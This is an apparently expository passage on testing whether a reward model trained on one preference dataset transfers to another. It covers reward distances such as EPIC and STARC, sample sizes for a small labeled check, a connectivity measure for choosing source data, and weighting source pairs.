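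The researchers also designed a reward to defeat the method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, which it rewarded more than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was almost zero when measured on the steps of an expert policy, which never went near the spot, but 0.40 when measured on a mixture of expert and random behavior. A developer therefore has to measure the distance on a broad sample of behavior, including behavior that a good policy would avoid.

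*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that EPIC does not bound regret measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, which they consider the more relevant measure. Their own distances account for the environment's behavior and give upper and lower bounds on this regret. Over 49,152 pairs of random rewards, one of their distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

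All these distances require the target reward, which a developer considering reuse doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting the largest group of similar ones. This may catch training errors, but reward models trained on the same source judgments could all have learned the same wrong criterion.

### A small labeled sample

The most direct test is to have target raters judge some target pairs and count how often the source reward model agrees with them. A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a moderate effect. To distinguish an accuracy of $p$ from the 50% expected by chance, the number of pairs needed is about

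$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 and the denominator is 0.1. Squaring the ratio and rounding up gives 194 pairs, which take about 16 hours at five minutes per pair.

| True accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
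| 55% or 45% | 783 |
| 60% or 40% | 194 |
| 65% or 35% | 85 |
| 70% or 30% | 47 |

The calculation allows for differences in both directions because accuracy below 50% is the clearest sign of a reversed criterion. With 194 pairs, a result above 57% or below 43% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Rater errors make the reward model look less accurate than it is. Suppose the model follows the target criterion on 75% of pairs, and each rater applies that criterion correctly 80% of the time. The measured accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. Having several people judge each pair reduces this problem and shows how much the raters agree.

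Average accuracy can also hide a group of requests on which the reward model is usually wrong. A model that is right on 70% of ordinary requests and 20% of sensitive ones scores 60% overall if a fifth of the requests are sensitive. A random sample of 194 pairs would include only about 39 sensitive ones, so a developer who suspects that preferences conflict on sensitive requests should sample more of them and report accuracy separately for each group.

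The reward model should beat chance and also simple alternatives, such as choosing the longer response or using a model trained only on the target labels. Comparing two reward models takes more data than testing one against chance, because the only informative pairs are those on which exactly one model is right. If these make up 30% of the pairs and the models' true accuracies differ by 5 percentage points, the test needs about 940 pairs in total. A small sample can therefore detect a badly mismatched criterion much more easily than mild negative transfer.

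### Choosing the source data

When several source datasets are available, a developer may want to rank them before collecting target labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proposes a measure called connectivity for this purpose:

$$\text{connectivity} = \min_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{target}}(f-g)}$$

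Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring rules the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives the two responses in a source pair. Connectivity is low if two rules score the source pairs almost identically but differ on target responses, because we then can't tell from the source judgments which rule is right. For example, if quality and length are uncorrelated in the target, source comparisons in which they correlate at 0.9 have a tenth of the connectivity of comparisons in which they are uncorrelated.

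The paper calculated connectivity for the four reward models that it tested on UltraFeedback pairs. The margin in this table is the typical difference between two scores:

| Source of the judgments | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

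The forum votes in Stanford Human Preferences had the highest connectivity and were the best substitute for UltraFeedback's own judgments, even though their margin was small. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than Anthropic's data despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. In simulations, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy was not always good when connectivity was high. Like the divergence, connectivity doesn't depend on the target labels, so it can't detect conflicting criteria either.

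Selection methods that use target labels can respond to such conflicts. Driss and colleagues compared their learned weights with methods that estimate how much each source pair helps on the target and keep only the best pairs. The learned weights reached a loss of 0.578 on the held-out science, mathematics and programming judgments, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best of the other methods. When some of these methods kept only a small share of the pairs, they favored longer responses, which may have led the reward model to use length as a shortcut.

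A simple formula can also calculate the weights from numerical representations of the prompt and responses. Driss and colleagues fitted one on a set with about 45,000 of the Arena pairs, and it also improved training when they applied it to the whole collection. A developer could therefore use a subset to learn what makes source pairs useful, then apply the result to new data.

Which pairs are useful depends on what the reward model is for. In another experiment, the researchers wanted reward models to rank chatbots as Arena's users did. Across nine tests with chatbots left out of training, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights chosen to predict individual judgments, and 0.95 with weights chosen for the ranking itself.

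A developer can also keep checking a source during training. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) describes a method that chooses among several source reward models while a policy learns from target feedback. It estimates how often responses selected with each source beat those of the current policy, and uses a source only if its responses win by a sufficient margin. The method can therefore stop using a source that helped a weak policy once the policy has improved. The experiments on news summarization used another reward model to decide which response was better, so they did not test whether the method works with human feedback.
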